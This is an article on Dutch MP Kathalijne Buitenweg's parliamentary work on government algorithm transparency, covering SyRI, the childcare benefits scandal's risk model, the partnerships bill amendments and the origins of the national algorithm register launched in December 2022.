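# Kathalijne Buitenweg and the Dutch government's algorithm register

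## Background: the benefits scandal, SyRI and what a member of parliament can do

Kathalijne Buitenweg is a Dutch politician who sat in the House of Representatives, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, for the green party GroenLinks from March 2017 to March 2021. She campaigned for people outside the government to be able to see and check its algorithms. In December 2022, the government launched a public algorithm register, a website where public bodies describe algorithms they use. The register fits what Buitenweg had argued for. Official papers trace it to a motion that her party leader, Jesse Klaver, tabled in January 2021, and to a later one by Laurens Dassen of the party Volt. Buitenweg did not sign Klaver's motion, and Dassen's came after she had left parliament.

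Buitenweg spent ten years in the European Parliament before joining the House. According to the Green European Journal's short profile, *Kathalijne Buitenweg*, she had also been a commissioner of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, and in the House she worked mainly on justice and home affairs. I4ADA, an institute for accountability in the digital age, also lists the police and the intelligence service among her subjects. She later took up digital policy, and from 2019 to 2020 she chaired a temporary committee on the "Digital Future", which looked at how the House itself should deal with digitalisation. According to the proceedings of the Tweede Kamer (the House's Dutch name), when members debated the committee's report, *Update vereist* ("Update required"), the Christian Democrat Van der Molen called it clear and alarming about how much parliament still had to do.

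When the Speaker, Khadija Arib, said goodbye to the departing members on 30 March 2021, she named the protection of citizens' privacy as a constant theme of Buitenweg's speeches and gave her part of the credit for a new standing committee on digital affairs (Tweede Kamer, *Afscheid vertrekkende leden*, 2021). Buitenweg then moved to the Council of State, which advises the government on bills. GroenLinks had been in opposition for all four years, so she could seldom win a vote without help from the governing parties.

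### From a decision rule to a risk score

An algorithm is a series of steps that turns an input into an output. The simplest ones in government are rules that an official could apply by hand, such as refusing an allowance if the applicant's income is above the limit. A decision tree combines several such rules, so that the answer to one question determines the next. A risk model estimates which cases deserve a closer look. Its makers can choose the factors themselves or let software derive them from past cases. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a report on the benefits scandal, defines "self-learning" algorithms in its glossary as those that learn from experience and change how they work without a human programming each change.

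SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, was a Dutch government system that linked personal data to flag possible fraud. According to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the State told the court that each risk indicator carried a number of points, with more points for indicators that rarely occurred. Officials fixed a cut-off beforehand to separate potential hits from everyone else.

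Take a cut-off of 10 points. A man on social assistance has a bank account that he never reported to the municipality, which scores 7, and his balance has shot up within a year, which scores 5. His total of 12 makes him a potential hit, and someone opens his file. His neighbour has only the growing balance, stays at 5 and hears nothing. (The point values are illustrative, but both indicators appear in the law's legislative history.)

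The score only puts the man in the queue for a check; it is not a finding of guilt. But the choice of indicators determines who is put in that queue, and an innocent-looking indicator can stand in for a forbidden one. Amnesty calls such an indicator a "proxy". An example is a postal code that correlates with nationality or ethnicity.

In an opinion the judges quoted, the Advisory Division of the Council of State warned that officials who use a self-learning model do not understand why it links one fact to another. An authority that relies on such a model therefore cannot give proper reasons for its decisions.

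### The benefits scandal

Parents in the Netherlands can claim a childcare allowance from the tax authority. To catch incorrect claims early, the authority scored applications with a risk model. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines*, the web page that accompanies the report, lists nationality among the risk factors. DutchNews.nl (2021) quotes the model's category as "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". Two parents could submit otherwise identical applications and receive different scores because only one was a Dutch citizen.

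The scores led to disaster because of how the authority then treated parents. It took them for fraudsters, often over small mistakes or missing papers, stopped their allowance and demanded back years of payments. It also kept secret blacklists for two decades, according to a news article in the AI Incident Database, an archive of cases in which AI systems caused harm. The lists mixed credible signals of fraud with unsubstantiated ones. Being listed raised a parent's risk score, and people on the lists could not find out why they were listed or defend themselves. In the summer of 2020, the Dutch data protection authority ruled that parts of the tax authority's working method between 2014 and 2018 had been discriminatory and unlawful, according to Computable, a Dutch IT news site.

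The algorithm was only part of the benefits scandal. Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021) calls it a small, though important and neglected, aspect, although this question-and-answer sheet was written to draw attention to the risk model. Officials and strict recovery rules were responsible for the rest. A public description of the model might have exposed the nationality factor sooner, but it would not have stopped anyone from demanding repayment.

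According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), the authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers, mostly from low-income families, and hit ethnic minorities disproportionately. About 69,500 parents applied to the redress scheme before it closed at the end of 2023, according to a progress report in the Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's official publications. Not all of these applicants turned out to be victims. Recognised victims received at least €30,000, and €40,400 on average, according to a government letter to the Staten-Generaal, the two houses of parliament. In answers to the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate (2026), the government put total compensation by the end of 2025 at just over €1.7 billion. Dividing that total by the average gives roughly 42,000 recognised parents,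 not counting their children.

The work was still going on in the summer of 2026. In a letter of 3 July, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), the responsible junior minister wrote that the operation was moving towards completion and acknowledged questions in the House about possible overcompensation.

A motion by Bart Snels, a GroenLinks colleague of Buitenweg, led to parliament's inquiry into the childcare allowance, as the Speaker recalled in the Tweede Kamer's *Afscheid van de heer Snels (GroenLinks)* (2021). The committee, chaired by the Christian Democrat Chris van Dam, questioned ministers and officials in public and published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020. The committee concluded that the handling of the allowance had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it blamed parliament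 and the administrative courts as well as the government. The government resigned in January 2021, the same month as Klaver's motion.

### SyRI and the court in The Hague

SyRI belonged to a different ministry and was larger in scale. The tax authority's model scored claims for one allowance, whereas SyRI combined the files of many public bodies to look for breaches of labour law and fraud involving benefits, allowances and taxes. Buitenweg had dealt with SyRI since a motion in 2018.

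Officials were already comparing records in this way before Parliament gave SyRI a legal basis from 2014. In a project that started in 2005, they checked the living situation of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities by comparing their records with water companies' consumption figures. Under the SyRI law, two or more bodies, such as a municipality, the tax authority and a benefits agency, could ask the Minister of Social Affairs to run a project. They handed over data from up to seventeen categories, ranging from work and tax to housing and civic integration. A processor replaced the names with codes, linked the files and compared them with the risk model. Analysts at the ministry's inspectorate then looked at the decoded hits and removed the false ones. For each person who remained, the minister sent out a "risk report", which meant that the person was worth investigating. The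 report could stay in a register for two years, and nobody had to tell the person about it.

A coalition of civil rights groups and two private individuals sued the State, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. On 5 February 2020 The Hague District Court ruled that the SyRI legislation breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, home and correspondence. Article 8 allows the state to interfere with private life where this is necessary in a democratic society. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a good enough reason to interfere, citing the State's uncontested figure of €153 million in social security fraud. But they found that the legislation did not properly balance that aim against the intrusion, because the use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable".

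Secrecy counted against the State. It refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that citizens could then adjust their conduct. As a result, the judges could not establish what kind of system SyRI was. The claimants said it involved deep learning and data mining, while the State described a "simple decision tree" that compared existing records. The court assumed in the State's favour that SyRI did not use deep learning, but noted that the law allowed it and that the court could not check. It also found it hard to see how anyone could contest a risk report without knowing how it had been produced.

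The case also concerned discrimination. The State confirmed at the hearing that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The claimants argued that more checks in a poor neighbourhood turn up more irregularities there, which confirms its reputation and leads to more checks. The court found a risk that the system would make links based on low income or a migration background, and it could not tell from the legislation whether the safeguards removed that risk. It did not find that SyRI had discriminated. In *Dutch Ruling a Victory for Rights of the Poor* (2020), Human Rights Watch read the judgment as a demand for transparency to guard against abuses of privacy.

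That reading is fair, but the judgment is narrower than its reputation. The court also objected to the amount of data and to the lack of an independent review before each project. It did not forbid risk profiling as such, and it left open that a model might stay secret if other legal safeguards made up for the lack of insight. The ruling did not oblige the government to publish a list of its algorithms, so anyone who wanted one had to get it through politics. Two weeks later, in a committee debate on the police, DENK member Azarkan asked for a test against fundamental rights before the government uses a technology, so that citizens would not have to go to court afterwards (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een algemeen overleg*, 2020). The argument over profiling continues. In May 2026 a state commission against discrimination and racism urged the government to stop profiling citizens through large-scale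 data analysis, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026).

### Questions, amendments and motions

The written question is the easiest tool for a member of the House to use, because it needs no vote and no allies. In *Het gebruik van kunstmatige intelligentie in zedenzaken*, Buitenweg (2019) asked the Minister of Justice about a chatbot that researchers at Maastricht University had built for victims of sexual violence. She asked whether it ran on an algorithm that interprets citizens' emotions, and whether the government might use it. Answers usually take a few weeks. In *Vragen van het lid Ergin (DENK) aan de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ergin and Palmen, 2025), an exchange about redress for the benefits scandal, the answer came nineteen days after the question. A written question can force a minister to take a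 public position, but not to change policy.

An amendment changes the text of a bill, and if the House adopts it and the bill passes, the new words become law. For example, the member Sven Koopmans used one to help put a provision on fundamental rights and the democratic rule of law into the constitution. But an amendment needs a bill to attach to, so a member who wants to oblige public bodies by law to publish their algorithms has to wait for a suitable bill or write one.

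A motion is a request or opinion that the House puts to a vote, with no bill required. Members can adopt it even when the minister advises against it. The government is expected to respond, but no law compels it to do what the motion asks. If it ignores the motion, it risks angering the House and, in the extreme case, losing its confidence. In the 2021 farewell session, as published by the Tweede Kamer, Arib praised a departing member's motions for more openness about the renovation of the parliament buildings and added that the government must also carry them out. Another departing member, Madeleine van Toorenburg, complained that colleagues now announce motions in their first speaking turn, as a threat, before they have tried to persuade the minister.

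Not every motion reaches a vote. A member can have a motion "held over" (*aangehouden*), which postpones the vote, often because the minister has promised a letter or the motion does not yet have a majority. The House takes no position on it until the member brings it back for a vote. The government can also "take over" a motion (*overgenomen*). The minister agrees to it during the debate, and if no member objects, there is no vote. The minister is then politically committed to carrying out the motion, but this commitment is no more legally binding than an adopted motion.

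## What Buitenweg asked for, 2018 to 2020

Buitenweg's record on algorithms starts with two motions she co-signed. Kees Verhoeven of D66, a liberal party in the governing coalition, wrote both and tabled them on 6 June 2018, in a short plenary debate that rounded off a House committee's discussion about big data. The proceedings, the Tweede Kamer's *Big data en de bescherming van persoonsgegevens*, also contain a motion of her own and the minister's first objections.

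### Publish the algorithm, or audit it

Motion 117 dealt with algorithms that considerably affect citizens. Its signatories, who included Michiel van Nispen of the Socialist Party, wanted the government to aim to publish how these algorithms work, their source code and information about the data files they use. They accepted that some algorithms could stay secret for weighty reasons. In those cases, they wanted the government to run a technical audit for unintended discrimination and other harm, and publish the result.

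Motion 118, which only Verhoeven and Buitenweg signed, was about SyRI and was stricter. They asked the government to publish information about SyRI's data files, algorithms and methods of analysis, and to audit the system.

Buitenweg told the House that people must be able to trace how the government reaches a decision, and that "the computer says no" cannot be an answer. She argued that assumptions get into these systems through the choice of data as well as the algorithm, so someone has to be able to test them.

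Jan Middendorp of the conservative-liberal VVD said that algorithms abroad that discriminate by skin colour were despicable, and that the Netherlands would of course never do such a thing. When Buitenweg asked whether he was certain, he said he hoped so. She then asked whether his party would agree to have all algorithms tested, especially in security, by some sort of committee if it could not be done in public. Middendorp replied that this more or less repeated the motion. In those years, the tax authority's risk model for the childcare allowance took into account whether applicants were Dutch citizens.

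Buitenweg wanted publication, but she would settle for a closed committee if it gave a competent outsider access. This fallback matters when comparing her request with a register.

Sander Dekker, the Minister for Legal Protection, agreed that the government should set a good example, but he saw limits, including intellectual property and what is technically possible. His main worry was that people would game the rules. The tax authority uses formulas and decision trees to spot unusual returns, and dishonest taxpayers could adjust their returns if those methods were published. He also expected an enormous workload, because the government has so many algorithms. He asked Verhoeven to postpone motion 117, and offered to send a letter on the consequences and to look at some kind of quality test for algorithms that had to stay secret. Verhoeven agreed on condition that his co-signatories, including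 Buitenweg, did too, and they nodded.

Tamara van Ark, the junior minister for social affairs, was responsible for SyRI. Two days later, in the Ministerie van SZW's *Motie van de leden Verhoeven en Buitenweg, nr. 118* (2018), she advised against the motion. Opponents of SyRI had sued the State in March, and she did not want to release the information outside the court case or audit the system during it. Her ministry had also refused a freedom of information request for the risk model, arguing that offenders would adapt to it. She stressed that SyRI only compared existing records and that officials investigated any discrepancy before taking a decision.

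Later events weakened her first argument, in which she implied that the courtroom was the proper place for disclosure. The State withheld the risk model from the judges too, and they counted this secrecy against it in their 2020 ruling.

Verhoeven had said he wanted a clear statement from the House on SyRI at some point, but he held over motion 118 when it came up for a vote (Tweede Kamer, *Stemmingen moties Big data en de bescherming van persoonsgegevens*, 2018).

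### Dekker's long answer

The promised letter came on 9 October 2018. In it, the Minister voor Rechtsbescherming (2018) distinguished "technical transparency" from "explainability", which motion 117 had treated as one. Technical transparency means publishing the source code, the data and, for self-learning systems, the training data. Explainability means that someone can account for an outcome in plain language: what the algorithm is for, what type of data it uses, which variables were decisive and what rules it applies. Dekker thought explainability could be preferable. A model may weigh thousands of characteristics, and a reader who can see them all may still not see which ones determined the outcome.

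He listed five drawbacks:

- A duty to explain can rule out complex algorithms that would be useful, for example in health care or traffic management.
- Publishing code can expose trade secrets and weaken the incentive to develop algorithms, including those that companies build for the government.
- Training data may contain personal data, and anonymising them makes them less informative.
- Professional fraudsters who know a risk model's thresholds can stay below them.
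- Extra duties of disclosure cost officials time.

Dekker's objection about workload was that a single large agency might run hundreds or even thousands of simple decision trees. Most of these seemed to translate published laws and policy rules one for one, so publishing them would add little. That is a reasonable objection to publishing everything, but the motion covered only algorithms with a considerable impact. This limit only partly answers the objection, because even a simple rule that grants or refuses an allowance has a considerable impact on the applicant. Dekker conceded that the more complex algorithms might be exactly the ones the motion was about.

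The fraud argument is stronger, but it applies to some parts of a model more than others. People who know the amount that triggers an alarm can stay under it. Knowing that a model uses nationality would help them very little, though it would be very useful to a journalist or a judge. The argument also does not apply to the second half of the motion, because an auditor can examine a model without publishing its thresholds.

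The letter also showed a gap in the law. When an authority takes a decision wholly or partly by automated means, the courts require it to let the person affected check its choices, data and assumptions. The GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, also requires it to inform that person. Neither requirement automatically covers a tool like SyRI, an algorithm that only estimates who might be breaking the rules so that inspectors know where to look. Citizens could ask for information about such a tool, but the government might refuse.

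Dekker said it was too early to judge the motion and asked Verhoeven to keep it on hold until early 2019, when working groups would have drawn up guidelines.

The guidelines did not appear until October 2019. In the meantime, the House had adopted a related motion by Verhoeven and the Christian Democrat Van der Molen on supervising the government's use of algorithms, with GroenLinks in favour, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemming motie Digitale Overheid* (2019). Dekker presented the guidelines partly as a response to that motion.

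By then his position had changed considerably. The Minister voor Rechtsbescherming (2019) wrote that existing law did too little against the risks of algorithmic analysis. He proposed a statutory duty to tell the general public about government profiling, even where no automated decision followed. Public bodies would have to describe the purpose of the profiling, its expected consequences, the type of data and the safeguards for quality, for instance in a privacy statement on their websites. He also suggested that government bodies should not use algorithms too complex to reasonably explain. But guidelines are not binding, and the legal duty was still only a plan. No vote on motion 117 or motion 118 has been found.

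### Going to court together

In motion 119, which was her own, Buitenweg asked the government to explore ways of widening collective proceedings and to report back to the House. She argued that many data projects affect society as a whole, while the right to complain still depends largely on harm to an individual. The Scientific Council for Government Policy, which advises the cabinet, had recommended in 2016 giving civil rights organisations a stronger position in court so that they could put the wider effects of such projects to a judge.

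Dekker accepted the motion immediately, so there was no vote. This was easy for him because the motion committed him only to looking into the matter. It still belongs with the other two, because published code is of little use to a citizen who cannot read it and cannot prove they were harmed, but an organisation with lawyers and programmers can use it.

### Companies, and a parliament that could not keep up

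Buitenweg's next two motions did not concern the government's own algorithms. In June 2019 she addressed companies that use algorithms to decide whom to serve. The cabinet considered it unacceptable for a company to refuse goods or services to groups of people on the basis of an algorithm alone, but thought a company could ask some groups for additional information first. In *Motie van het lid Buitenweg*, Buitenweg (2019) objected that this extra requirement could itself be indirect discrimination, and asked the government to investigate how to prevent it.

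In the debate, Dekker left the decision on the motion to the House, provided he could also examine what indirect discrimination meant (Tweede Kamer, *Bescherming persoonsgegevens*, 2019). He said he would try to include the subject in his forthcoming guidelines. On 2 July the House adopted the motion, with only the far-right Forum voor Democratie (FvD) voting against (Tweede Kamer, *Stemmingen moties Bescherming persoonsgegevens*, 2019).

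Meanwhile Buitenweg chaired the temporary committee on the digital future. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een rondetafelgesprek* (2019) lists three participants in the 2018 debate on big data, Verhoeven, Middendorp and Van Dam, among the members at one of the committee's hearings. The committee's report, *Update vereist* (May 2020), concluded that politicians were failing to steer digitalisation, partly because responsibility for the subject was scattered. Its main recommendation was a standing committee on digital affairs after the next election.

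The Tweede Kamer's *Meer parlementaire grip op digitalisering* records the House's debate on the report that September. Buitenweg's party colleague Laura Bromet gave the coronavirus app as a new example. She said the health committee had dealt with it, although the crucial questions were about privacy, Bluetooth and whether Google and Apple would be left with an infrastructure for surveillance. The VVD member Van Gent liked the plan but feared disputes between the new committee and the old ones over who was responsible for what. The Christian Democrat Van der Molen worried that other members would treat digital matters as somebody else's job. The House did get its standing committee, but the recommendation only changed who in parliament would ask about algorithms and did not oblige any public body to disclose one.

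In June 2020, a few weeks after the report came out, Buitenweg (2020), in *Motie van het lid Buitenweg*, asked the cabinet to map the risks of far-reaching AI algorithms in the private sector. She also asked it to examine whether companies could use the guidelines and impact assessments meant for public bodies, and how policy could encourage this until European law arrived. In the Tweede Kamer debate, *Kunstmatige intelligentie en sleuteltechnologieën*, she argued that the Netherlands had to do its own homework and not leave everything to the European legislator.

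Mona Keijzer, the junior minister for economic affairs, advised against the motion. She said that research was already under way and that national measures were premature because digital business almost always crosses borders. Buitenweg asked whether the research covered impact assessments. Keijzer did not have the details to hand, so Buitenweg went ahead with the motion.

The House rejected the motion on 9 June. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Kunstmatige intelligentie en sleuteltechnologieën* (2020) shows that after the result, Attje Kuiken of the Labour Party said her party was in favour after all and that she had been too quick. The chair had her remark put in the record but did not reopen the vote. Counted by party, Labour's nine seats would have raised support from 67 to 76 of the 150 members, a majority.

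### The partnerships bill of December 2020

Her most concrete results came at the end of the year, when the House considered a bill she could amend, on data processing by partnerships. The bill was meant to make it easier for groups of public bodies and private parties to share data about money laundering, fraud, organised crime and people with complex problems. It named four partnerships and allowed the government to add others by decree. The government could also use decrees to permit automated analysis, in which algorithms search the pooled data for patterns or compare people with a profile.

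In the committee debate of 7 December (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een wetgevingsoverleg*, 2020), Buitenweg accepted that the partnerships needed to share data more easily, but the automated analysis was perhaps her party's greatest objection. Ferd Grapperhaus, the Minister of Justice and Security, had written that the bill differed from SyRI because SyRI had used risk models that nobody could test and had not informed the people concerned. Buitenweg asked him what the difference was, whether the partnerships would inform people, and whether anyone could test their models.

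Under the bill, the partnerships had to give the public an accessible explanation of the patterns, indicators or other logic behind an analysis. Buitenweg welcomed this but did not think it was enough. A minister could tell a very good story about roughly how a system worked, but she still could not check it. "I want to be able to look under the bonnet," she said, or at least to have someone else look. She also asked who would watch for discrimination and feedback loops, because government holds more data on people who are less able to fend for themselves. If this was the data protection authority's job, she said, the minister should find money for it, because its backlog was already so large that its chairman called it laughable.

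She reminded her colleagues, too, that the House had passed the SyRI law without even debating it, "to our shame".

Buitenweg's name is on three amendments. In the earliest, number 8, she proposed that the whole law lapse five years after taking effect, because nobody could yet foresee the risks of sharing data on this scale (Buitenweg, *Amendement van het lid Buitenweg*, 2020). If an evaluation favoured the new powers, the minister could introduce another bill. That would have shifted the burden of proof to the government. The House rejected the amendment on 17 December, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemming Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (2020).

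Amendment 9, *Amendement van de leden Van Nispen en Buitenweg* (Van Nispen and Buitenweg, 2020), removed an exception from this bill. The exception allowed a partnership not to explain its patterns and indicators if one of its participants thought there were weighty reasons not to. Van Nispen and Buitenweg argued that people often do not know that a computer is analysing their data, and that a mistake can be impossible to undo afterwards. The House adopted the amendment with the support of the parties that had backed the five-year limit and Geert Wilders's PVV, whose votes gave it a majority. The VVD and the Christian Democrats voted against. Buitenweg herself had signed a motion in 2018 that included an exception for weighty reasons.

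Buitenweg's amendment 13 (*Amendement van het lid Buitenweg*, 2020) barred the partnerships from using, in their automated analysis, algorithms whose outcomes people cannot trace and check. She cited the benefits scandal and SyRI, and wrote that the rule left no room for self-learning algorithms whose outcomes are no longer traceable. The House adopted the amendment unanimously. Dekker had suggested much the same principle the year before, which probably helped it pass.

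In her explanatory note, Buitenweg wrote that she wanted the models to be scientifically validated and open to audit by supervisors and scientists, but the wording she added to the law doesn't require either. A traceable outcome can also still be unfair. For example, a model that openly gave ten points to everyone without a Dutch passport would meet the rule's traceability requirement.

In a separate motion, number 17, Van Nispen and Buitenweg (2020, *Motie van de leden Van Nispen en Buitenweg*) asked the government to clarify how the partnerships would be obliged to prevent discrimination and other human rights violations, and who would supervise this. They saw a greater danger where private parties took part, because such parties do not exist to serve the public. The House adopted the motion with only the PVV and FvD against, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemming andere motie Wet gegevensverwerking*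 (2020). The motion placed the government under a political obligation to explain the safeguards, but not to add any.

GroenLinks still voted against the bill, as the Eerste Kamer's *Overzicht van stemmingen in de Tweede Kamer* (2020) shows. The House passed it with both of her successful amendments and sent it to the Senate, which passed it in 2024. The law took effect in 2025.

### How her proposals differ from a register

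There is no known motion, written question or article in which Buitenweg asks for an algorithm register. Her proposals overlap with a register but would have worked differently.

| | What it makes visible | To whom | Exceptions | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion 117 (2018) | Working, source code, information on data files | Everyone | Weighty reasons, but then an audit with a public result | A request to "strive", never known to have reached a vote |
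| Amendment 9 (2020) | Patterns, indicators or other logic of a partnership's analysis | The public | None | Binding, as part of an act of parliament |
| Amendment 13 (2020) | Nothing by itself; outcomes must be traceable | Whoever does the checking | None | Binding, as part of an act of parliament |
| Algorithm register (2022) | Descriptions of algorithms that public bodies use | Everyone | Law enforcement | No general legal duty |

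The table takes the register's weak points from later political papers. In *Motie van het lid Leijten*, Leijten (2023) described the register as non-binding, with many algorithms missing, no information on the content of the algorithms and an exemption for law enforcement. In September 2025 the junior minister responsible, the Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties (2025), was still reporting to the House on whether a legal duty to register would be opportune.

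A register is weaker than what Buitenweg asked for in 2018. It publishes descriptions of algorithms, much like the accessible story she told Grapperhaus she could not check. An exemption for law enforcement also leaves out part of the security field, where she had most wanted someone to test the algorithms, behind closed doors if necessary.

Buitenweg's motions and amendments set conditions for algorithms that were already known, such as SyRI or the analyses of four named partnerships. They did not require the government to say which algorithms it had, and in that respect a register goes further than anything she proposed. A parent whose allowance application went through a risk model in 2016 would have had to learn that the model existed before asking for its source code.

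## How the Interior Ministry came to build the register

### Klaver's motion

The request for a register came out of the House's debate on the benefits scandal on 19 January 2021. The proceedings are in the Tweede Kamer's *Verklaring van de minister-president en verslag van de ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag* (2021). The whole cabinet had just resigned, and one member warned Geert Wilders that replacing one or a few people would not solve the problem. The members tabled 41 motions. In number 16, Klaver, Azarkan and colleagues (2021), in *Motie van het lid Klaver c.s*, asked the government to do three things:

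- stop using nationality, ethnicity and place of birth in every risk model, risk profile, selection system and blacklist in government;
- make sure that self-learning algorithms in risk models do not use these indicators either;
- set up an algorithm register describing which algorithms the government uses, for what purpose and on the basis of which datasets, so that everyone can watch for discrimination.

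The signatories argued that deleting nationality from a model is not enough, because place of birth, postcode or even IP address can serve as a proxy. Their ban covered place of birth but not postcodes or IP addresses, and no ban could list everything that correlates with ethnicity. To catch the other proxies, they relied on outsiders to look through the register and notice suspicious models.

How well that works depends on how detailed the register is. If an entry lists the population register as a data source, a reader can't tell from that alone whether the model uses nationality, place of birth or address, all of which the population register holds. Klaver asked for the datasets, but the motion Buitenweg co-signed in 2018 also covered source code, where a programmer could have looked up the variables.

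Klaver's seven co-signatories were Azarkan (DENK), Jetten (D66), Marijnissen (Socialist Party), Ploumen (Labour), Ouwehand (Party for the Animals), Van Brenk (the pensioners' party 50PLUS) and the independent Van Kooten-Arissen. Of their parties, only D66 was in the governing coalition. The House adopted the motion on 26 January, with only the PVV and FvD voting against, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Verklaring van de minister-president en verslag van de ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag*.

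That majority was less solid than it looks. The VVD, the Christian Democrats and two smaller Christian parties voted for Klaver's motion, which covered every risk model in government. But later in the same round of votes, they helped defeat a motion by Azarkan and Van Kooten-Arissen to ban the use of nationality or ethnicity in risk profiling for law enforcement. The House also refused to have the partnerships bill withdrawn, which it had passed a month earlier with Buitenweg's amendments.

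After the vote on number 16, Klaver's colleague Van der Lee asked for a letter on how the government would carry it out.

The register goes back to motion number 16, which is easy to confuse with a later motion on algorithms that Klaver also wrote, with Ploumen. They tabled the later motion in a debate about the secret cabinet minutes on the benefits scandal. Computable reported that they called on the government to stop using discriminatory algorithms as soon as possible.

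### From a study to a promised duty

The first reply came within three days and did not mention the register. On 29 January, Raymond Knops, the Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties (junior interior minister), told the House that the government would look for the use of nationality across all ministries and, because of Klaver's motion, the use of ethnicity and place of birth as well.

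From then on the government handled the motion in two parts. It combined the ban on origin data with a motion by Marijnissen about cleaning up tainted data, and each ministry searched its own files. Alexandra van Huffelen, Knops's successor as Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, reported the results in February 2023. The Justice Ministry had involved 61 organisations and ended eleven uses of origin data, three of them in risk models. At the Education Ministry, one unit used origin or sex in a risk model, which the ministry considered lawful and proper. Klaver had asked the government to exclude such data completely, but the ministries applied the weaker test of whether each use was legal.

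The register took longer. In June 2021 four ministers and junior ministers, including Knops and Dekker, sent the House *Voortgang AI en algoritmen* (2021), the cabinet's policy agenda on rules and supervision for algorithms. Officials had done the preparatory work after a policy paper by Middendorp, the VVD member whom Buitenweg had questioned in 2018 about testing algorithms.

The agenda contained eight actions, and the fifth was the response to Klaver. The government would first study the experience of Amsterdam, Utrecht and Rotterdam with their own registers, then run a trial with "a concrete transparency instrument, such as an algorithm register". In a table of instruments, the ministers left open whether they would choose a register, as the House had asked five months earlier, or something with a comparable function, and whether it would be binding.

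A trial committed the ministers to very little, but they had a reason for caution. They noted that they knew little about how existing transparency duties worked out for citizens, and that an organisation's knowledge and culture matter as well as its obligations.

Laurens Dassen of Volt went further in the debate on the Interior Ministry's budget. On 28 October 2021, Dassen, Leijten and colleagues (2021), in *Motie van het lid Dassen c.s*, asked the government to make use of the register compulsory for public bodies. They wrote that openness about algorithmic decisions helps people check the government's decisions about them. Dassen treated the register as already announced, although the ministers had promised only a trial in June. Buitenweg's former colleague Laura Bromet of GroenLinks was one of the seven signatories.

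The House adopted the motion on 2 November, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen Begroting Binnenlandse Zaken 2022*, but with a different majority. The VVD and the Christian Democrats, who had supported setting up a register, voted against making it compulsory. The PVV, which had opposed Klaver's motion, voted for Dassen's. The motion needed the PVV's 17 seats to pass, because its other supporters had only 74 of the 150 seats.

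The VVD and the Christian Democrats then formed a new government with D66 and the ChristenUnie. In their coalition agreement of January 2022, the four parties said the law should provide for checks on algorithms for discrimination and arbitrariness. Van Huffelen later based her case for the register on this passage, arguing that nobody can check an algorithm without knowing about it, so transparency had to come first.

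Members were meanwhile asking for algorithms to be checked before use. In March 2022, Bouchallikh and Dekker-Abdulaziz asked the government to require a human rights impact assessment, the IAMA, whenever public bodies use algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them (*Motie van de leden Bouchallikh en Dekker-Abdulaziz*, 2022). Utrecht University had developed the IAMA for the government to help organisations map the risks to human rights before they use an algorithm. The two members also wanted public bodies to publish the assessments where possible.

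Van Huffelen, the State Secretary for the Interior and Kingdom Relations, answered a series of such motions on 7 October 2022. She wrote that the cabinet was carrying out the House's wish and would require public bodies to draw up an algorithm register containing at least the high-risk algorithms. She also supported a compulsory assessment such as the IAMA in principle, but wanted to align it with the risk analysis in the coming EU AI Act.

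This was a much firmer commitment than the 2021 trial, though it had no legal force yet. The government estimated in *Overzicht acties moties*, an annex to the letter, that the policy and legal choices needed for a statutory basis would take about two years.

### The registers that already existed

Amsterdam, Rotterdam and The Hague already had algorithm registers when the ministry began building its own, as did UWV, the agency that pays unemployment and disability benefits, and the national office for identity data. Computable reported that these registers held only a small number of algorithms. Utrecht also had one, according to Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico-algoritmes* (2024).

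When public bodies keep separate registers, a citizen who wants to know whether any of them predicts benefit fraud has to find each website and compare descriptions in different formats. The ministry tried to solve both problems by providing one place to search and a standard format for describing algorithms.

The Interior Ministry (BZK) used a metadata standard for the register's descriptions, an agreed list of fields that every organisation fills in. A consortium of public bodies working on "public control of algorithms" had drawn it up. According to the ministry's letter announcing the launch, *Stand van zaken Algoritmeregister* (2022), the consortium drew on the Court of Audit's framework for testing algorithms, several impact assessment methods and existing registers, including Amsterdam's. It then tried out the standard in sessions with a broad group of public bodies.

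Van Huffelen named only Amsterdam's register as a source for the standard. She wrote more generally that the ministry had used lessons from pilots and from other organisations' registers, so it is unclear what, if anything, came from Rotterdam, The Hague or UWV. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid ran a pilot in 2022, in which several of its policy and executive organisations worked together on developing the register.

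The existing registers also influenced the division of labour. Organisations would keep and remain responsible for their own registers, and the central website would collect the descriptions. Amsterdam and the others would not have to start again, but the ministry would depend on hundreds of organisations to decide what to disclose and to describe it properly.

### The launch on 21 December 2022

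The last weeks were hurried. At an internal meeting on 2 December, Van Huffelen told her officials that she wanted to send the House a separate letter about the register before the Christmas recess. She also wanted the register to include nine algorithms that the Court of Audit, which examines government spending and policy, had investigated. These were a natural place to start because the organisations using them had already had to explain them to the Court.

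Only some of those organisations were ready in time. In the Ministerie van BZK's *Kamerbrief over het Algoritmeregister* (2022), an internal note of 15 December, officials told Van Huffelen that others would follow soon, but not before the launch, because they wanted to publish carefully. On that date there were 96 algorithms to search.

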